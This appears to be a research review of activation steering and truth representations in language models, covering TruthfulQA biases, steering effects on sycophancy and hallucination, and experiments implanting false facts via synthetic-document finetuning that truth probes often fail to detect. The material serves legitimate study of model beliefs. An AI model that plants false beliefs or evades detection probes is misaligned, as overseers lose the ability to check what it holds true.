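The style of the answers causes another problem. In a newer version of TruthfulQA, which *DISCO* (2025) describes, each question has one best correct answer and one best incorrect answer. A simple classifier can tell which answers are true with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions, where guessing gives 50%. It uses only six features:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
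- the number of negations
- the amount of hedging
- the number of words
- the average length of the words or word-pieces
- the variety of words

The first feature matters most for steering, because 25% of true answers open with a negation and only 6% of false answers do. Let **n** be the difference an opening negation makes to the activation at the end of an answer. The difference in means between true and false answers then contains 0.19**n** as well as any truth component. Steering along this difference in means could make the model open more answers with "No", which is often the right answer to a question about a misconception.

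Li and colleagues used an older version of TruthfulQA, with about three true and four false answers per question, so the 68.9% doesn't measure the bias in their data. They also found smaller improvements on three other benchmarks, which counts against the idea that the intervention only captured TruthfulQA's style. A more direct test would be to apply the same intervention to questions whose true answer begins with "Yes". If accuracy fell on those questions, part of the gain would come from the opening word.

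### From multiple choice to free text

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering on multiple-choice questions with steering on free text. The researchers added each vector with a positive sign to increase a behaviour and with a negative sign to reduce it. The first three columns of the table give the behaviour's average score in free text.

| Behaviour | Negative | None | Positive | Effect of the sign | Effect of steering either way |
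|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three. The effect of the sign is half the difference between the positive and negative scores. The effect of steering regardless of sign is the average of those two scores minus the unsteered score.

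Only the sycophancy vector worked as intended in free text. Steering in either direction made the models refuse less and hallucinate more. A vector that increases hallucination equally whether added or subtracted probably disrupts the model instead of controlling its truthfulness. A multiple-choice score might not reveal this, because the model only chooses between set answers.

Free text also exposed failures that a choice between options can't show. In 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, all 12 from Llama 3.1, the model failed to finish at least one reply within 4,096 tokens, so the researchers removed those sets.

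Steering can also change what a model does after it has answered. Models sometimes retract a wrong answer without being asked. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, links this to whether the model represents its answer as wrong while it is writing. That representation often differs from what the model appears to know when asked a separate factual question. Steering the representation changed how often models retracted answers, and steering towards "wrong" also made them try to check the answer further.

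The model's attempt to check its answer is more informative than another verdict, because a speaker who doubted the answer would also check it. But steering that made the model more doubtful in general would have the same effect. To distinguish doubt about a particular answer from general doubt, researchers could steer the activations for one of two answers in the same reply and see whether the model checks only that one.

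### A small gain for answers the model already favours

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* measured steering on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without asking for a verdict. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, borrowed from a different question. They measured

difference = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

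before and after steering. Directions specific to one kind of truthfulness raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the direction shared by all the kinds lowered it by 0.07.

These are changes in log-probability, so a change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the correct answer was 20 times as likely as the wrong one, it becomes 21 times as likely. If the two were equally likely, the chance of choosing correctly between them rises from 50% to about 51%, not 55%.

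The gain came mostly from questions the model already answered correctly, and it reached about 0.10 in the tenth of questions where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer.

Even this gain is weak evidence about free answers, because steering made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the correct one. If the wrong answer starts at 1% and the correct answer at 20%, a gain of 0.05 lowers the wrong answer to about 0.95%, and the model is no more likely to write the correct answer. The wrong answer also came from another question, so the model might not have written it even without steering.

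The paper suggests that the shared direction may be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. That would explain why a direction that lets a probe detect truth across many subjects is useless for steering. But the experiment steered the model in the same way on every question rather than toward accepting a particular claim, so it doesn't test whether a changed belief spreads.

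### Applying the four conditions for belief

Mendozza and Søgaard tested models against the conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for calling a representation a belief. They used linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, and got the most encouraging results from the heads.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models strongly separate true from false statements |
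| Use | Steering along probe directions reliably changes later behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data gives directions that work across subjects |

The second result's support for belief depends on which behaviour changed. Changing a "yes" to a "no" would show only that the direction affects output, whereas in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, the test is whether practical advice changes.

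Coherence matters just as much for whether a steered belief carries over to other claims. If a model represents "Paris is in Italy" and "Parisians speak Italian" along the same direction but doesn't keep the two consistent, changing the first need not change the second. With moderate coherence, steering may therefore change one claim without changing related ones. The uniformity result is also limited, because a direction that needs varied training data may be a mixture of several narrower ones, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests.

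### Facts implanted by training

*Believe It or Not* tests consequences much more thoroughly, though for facts that researchers put into a model by other means. One of its 24 false facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers compared three methods on Llama-3.3-70B:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt, the most persuasive of 20, argues for the fact.
- **AlphaEdit:** an algorithm edits the model's weights to replace one fact with another.
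- **Synthetic document finetuning:** the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents in which the fact is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Three tests check for consequences of the fact without asking about it directly. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The budget depends on the fact because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another model then judges whether each response fits the false fact or the true one, and the researchers leave out unclear cases.

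Prompting and finetuning both changed these answers, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. The two successful methods came apart under pressure.

| Test | Prompting | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | mostly follow the false fact | mostly follow the false fact |
| Criticism and debate | the model often gives up the false fact | the model mostly keeps it, except for absurd facts |
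| Ordinary truth probe | mostly reads the false fact as true | mostly reads the false fact as true |
| Probe trained to detect implanted facts | usually detects them | misses many of the most plausible ones |

The prompting column gives a reason for caution in interpreting steering experiments. A model prompted with a false fact reasons from it, and an ordinary truth probe classifies the fact as true, but the model often drops it when another model argues against it. The prompted model may have accepted the fact only as an assumption for the conversation. If steering changes what a model infers from a claim, that is better evidence of a changed belief than a changed verdict on the claim itself, but it isn't proof.

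Finetuning also has limits. A model finetuned to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing the model with only one question would have suggested either belief or disbelief, depending on the wording.

The last row of the table comes from a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the model, then trained probes to find the false ones in subjects the probes hadn't been trained on. The probes missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's original training data, and three of the five dated shortly before it. They detected most of the other false facts. That doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because the invented documents express surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and a probe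 could detect traces of that style.

### Which of these tests have reached steering

*Believe It or Not* did not include activation steering. Later papers that build on it also change models by training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the debates and the questions about consequences to a finetuned model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) finetunes a model on many facts at once so that it treats any new fact in a marked part of its prompt as real knowledge. On some tests, this works nearly as well as finetuning separately on each fact, but on others it does worse.

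No published study appears to have steered a model along a truth direction and then tested it on the related tasks, estimates or debates. The experiment with premises about New York partly covers the test on internal representations, since it applies a probe to claims that follow from the steered one. The retractions Yang studied are related to the tests of self-criticism, but they concern the model's own answers, not a false claim that a researcher has made it accept.

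Adapting these tests would need care because finetuning changes the model permanently, while steering lasts only as long as the researcher applies it. In a debate, adding a truth direction at every token could make the opponent's arguments look true as well, so the researcher should steer only the activations on the false claim.

The claim also has to appear in the prompt before it can be steered, and a persuasive prompt can change what the model does with the claim even without steering. A test should therefore compare the steered and unsteered model on the same prompt. If the steered model believes the claim, it should rely on it more often in the oven code and the bakery budget, and defend it for longer when another model objects.
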